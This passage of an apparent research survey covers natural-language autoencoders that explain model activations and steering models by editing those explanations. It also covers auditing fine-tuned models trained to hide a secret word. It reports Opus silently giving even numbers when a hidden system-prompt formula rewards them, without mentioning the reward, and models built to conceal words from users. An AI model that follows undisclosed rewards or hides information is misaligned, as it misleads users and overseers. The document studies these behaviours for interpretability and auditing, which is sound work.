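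A more direct method is to replace *h* with the edited reconstruction, but this loses everything the reconstruction missed. In a toy example, the first entry of a vector measures "rabbit rather than mouse" and the second measures formality. The activation *h* is (0.8, 0.3). The reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.1) for the original explanation and (−0.6, 0.1) for the edited one, so it understates formality both times. Replacing *h* with the edited reconstruction would lower formality from 0.3 to 0.1, although the edit didn't concern formality. Subtracting the original reconstruction from the edited one gives (−1.2, 0), and adding this difference to *h* without rescaling gives (−0.4, 0.3), which keeps formality at 0.3.

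Subtraction therefore cancels any error that the two reconstructions share, but not errors that come from the edited words. For example, if the reconstructor associates mice with children's books, some of that association will end up in the steering vector.

### A rhyme about a mouse

In the first experiment, Opus completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". Explanations of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then steered Opus at the line break only.

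At strengths of 0.5 and above, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some completions were barely coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed. Steering may also have worked better because adjusting α can push the activation further than the edit alone would.

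The researchers point out a weakness in the experiment. The edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the vector might make "mouse" more likely whether or not Opus had planned anything.

### A penalty for even numbers

The second experiment avoids this problem because the edit doesn't name the desired answer. The user asks Opus for a random odd integer, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even integers. Opus always gives an odd number without the system prompt, but with it Opus almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward.

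The researchers edited explanations of the activation at the ">" that closes the formula's tag, changing "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the vectors from five explanations, which should reduce the influence of details that appear in only one. They then added the average at that token and sampled an answer. They repeated this ten times with new explanations.

Steering raised the rate of odd answers more than a random vector did, and Opus still always answered with a number. But the researchers warn that small changes to the prompt, or even to the numerical details of running the model, can change whether Opus answers with even numbers, and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

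### What a successful edit shows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the explanation captured Opus's "latent belief about the situation", which then influenced its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The steered state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers, and the vector would affect all three in the same way.

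The weaker reading seems right, because steering shows that the reconstructor can turn "even numbers are penalized" into a vector that affects Opus accordingly, which could happen even if the original explanation was wrong about what Opus represented. The random vector is also a weak control, since most random directions have little effect on a model. A vector from an unrelated edit about penalties would be a stronger one.

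The vector removes the claim about a reward and adds one about a penalty, and it would also help to test these two changes separately. If deleting the reward claim were enough to bring back odd answers, that would be better evidence that the activation had contained information about the reward and that Opus was using it.

### Steering through a whole solution

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) turned explanation edits into a direction that works on new questions. Reasoning models often check their work several times before answering, and many of the checks change nothing. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and chose 35 paragraph breaks in one correct solution to a competition problem, each followed by a word such as "Wait" or "But". In each explanation, he replaced the last paragraph, which predicted what would come next, with a fixed sentence predicting that the derivation would continue. He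 rescaled the 35 difference vectors to length 1 and averaged them into one direction.

Vitenko adds this direction at α = 1 while the model solves other problems, at every paragraph break after roughly the first 256 tokens. This step doesn't require running a verbalizer or reconstructor. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it wrote 31.3% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size he tried. Adding the direction reduced useful checks as well as useless ones. On hard problems, the model also switched to Chinese in 37% of its solutions.

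The NLA's FVE was only 0.304 on reasoning text, compared with 0.632 on web text and chats. Steering can therefore work without an accurate reconstruction of the whole activation. This is consistent with subtraction cancelling much of the error.

The steering may not require an accurate explanation either. In one explanation Vitenko prints, the verbalizer quotes a sentence that isn't in the solution. Directions built from other solutions were also nearly the same, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.999, perhaps because the inserted sentence was always the same. Vitenko acknowledges that he didn't test whether generic text, written without looking at any activation, would work as well. If it did, the steering would show that the reconstructor captures the edit's meaning but wouldn't show anything about the verbalizer.

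### HyperSteer's more direct training

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, train a language model to turn a steering prompt, such as a request to use C++ syntax, directly into a steering vector Δ. The researchers add Δ to the frozen target model's activations while the target answers an ordinary prompt *x*. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target's steered output and an answer *y* that follows both prompts:

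loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, with Δ added to the activations)

HyperSteer learns to produce whatever vector makes the desired answer likely, because the gradient passes back to it through the target model. An NLA's reconstructor never receives this kind of feedback.

The roughly 16,000 steering prompts come from labels of SAE features, with 72 ordinary prompts for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the desired answers. It also gave each of the resulting answers three scores from 0 to 2, for following the ordinary prompt, following the steering prompt and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

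| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, also reads the target's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, steering prompt only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 (a separately trained vector per concept) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| SAE feature directions | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |

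The target models are Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. "Seen" means that the steering prompt was in HyperSteer's training data. The best version of HyperSteer did better on unseen steering prompts than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it had trained on, but asking the model in words still worked better than HyperSteer for unseen prompts. The scores may also favor HyperSteer somewhat, because the same model wrote its training answers and judged its outputs.

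The version that reads only the steering prompt is the closest to an NLA's reconstructor, and it did much worse. The right vector probably depends on what the target model is already processing. An NLA edit partly accounts for this because it starts from an explanation of the activation it will change. *UniSteer* (2026) also starts from an existing activation. It uses a generative model to partly undo the activation under one text description and rebuild it under another.

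Sun and colleagues also trained the prompt-only version to reproduce ReFT-r1's vectors instead of the desired answers, using a loss that combined cosine and squared error. In a small test on ten concepts, this scored 0.511 on seen prompts and 0.375 on unseen ones, compared with 0.517 and 0.340 for training on answers. Matching vectors can therefore work about as well as training on answers, at least when the vectors are already good at steering. An NLA's targets are ordinary activations, which nobody has selected for steering.

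Nobody seems to have compared HyperSteer and NLA edits on the same task. They also serve different purposes. HyperSteer can produce a vector that makes a model write about rabbits, but that doesn't help an auditor find out whether the model was already planning to do so.

### Arithmetic on activations

Blasi Núñez and colleagues reverse the order, adding and subtracting activations before giving the result to the verbalizer. This is useful for comparing models only if the verbalizer can describe a combination of activations as a combination of meanings.

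They tested this with word analogies. For "man is to woman as king is to queen", they compute

*h*(woman) + *h*(king) − *h*(man)

and check whether the explanation mentions "queen". They built 30,176 such combinations from 573 word pairs, including capitals, currencies and past tenses, and used the NLAs that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of explanations named the target word, depending on the model, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Among explanations that mentioned neither added word, 91% to 95% named the target. The verbalizer might have produced "queen" from "king" alone, so the researchers looked separately at analogies where explanations of the third word never mentioned the target. The rate for these analogies was still 77% to 82%.

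These controls make a simple word association unlikely, but the verbalizer could still be completing the analogy itself. A vector that encoded only "Japan" and "capital city" would be enough for a language model to write "Tokyo".

### What fine-tuning changed

To compare a model with its fine-tuned version, Blasi Núñez and colleagues run both on the same text and subtract the activations at the same token:

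*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)

Whatever the two models have in common should largely cancel, so an explanation of the difference should describe what fine-tuning added.

An NLA trained on the original model also has to work on the fine-tuned one. For 20 versions of Qwen2.5-7B that each hide a secret word, FVE was about 0.1 higher than for the original. For the corresponding versions of Llama-3.3-70B, FVE fell by 0.31 on prompts that asked for the secret and by 0.08 on neutral prompts. The activations of these Llama versions had also moved furthest from the original model's. The NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The researchers recommend measuring how far the activations have moved before reusing an NLA.

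They then explained the differences on neutral prompts unrelated to secrets. The secret word appeared most reliably at tokens before the user's message. The best positions were formatting tokens around the system prompt for Qwen and Llama, and the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant." for Gemma-3-12B. The activations at these tokens can't depend on what the user writes later, so an auditor could sometimes recover the word without designing a special prompt or having the model generate anything.

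The start of the assistant's turn was the least informative part, but Bazzani and Mossing found the secret word most often there when they explained single activations from Qwen3-8B. The results may differ because a single activation contains many things, and the secret word stands out only when the model is about to answer, whereas subtraction can reveal a small change that is present from the beginning. The two studies also used different models and prompts, which may also explain the difference.

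The method produces false alarms. The Qwen NLA's explanations included "book" for 40% of the differences from models that were hiding some other word. An auditor who saw "book" in one explanation would need to check whether it also appeared for unrelated fine-tuned models.

A broader change was harder to identify. The researchers used three versions of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, which can make a model misbehave in other areas too. An AI agent tried to work out what the training had been about, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

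| What the agent used | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to each model, no activations | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines the logit lens, steering and another way of putting activations into words, and needs no training. The NLA explanations usually opened with the text's genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring format labels for the main finding. The explanations probably open this way because of the warm start.

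### Training an NLA to read differences

A difference vector lacks the large component that all of a model's activations share, so it is unlike the inputs the verbalizer was trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore continued training two of the NLAs on differences and analogies. They added 1 to the reconstruction reward whenever an explanation named the secret word or the analogy's answer. This bonus is as large as the reward for raising the cosine similarity by 0.5.

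Training used six models with secret words, and testing used seven others. For Qwen, the share of differences whose explanation named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Most wrong words remained rare, though the NLA began to mention "snow" too often. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Gemma's secret-word examples were all taken at the word "a", where the activation is the same for every prompt, so the training set contained only six distinct secret-word differences.

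The Qwen NLA's explanations named the hidden word more often, but they were less likely to indicate that the model was hiding something. Their likelihood of using words such as "hint" or "secret" fell by 9 percentage points on average. When the researchers halved the bonus, the Qwen NLA learned to describe a guessing game in nearly every explanation of the validation models, with no lasting improvement at finding the word.
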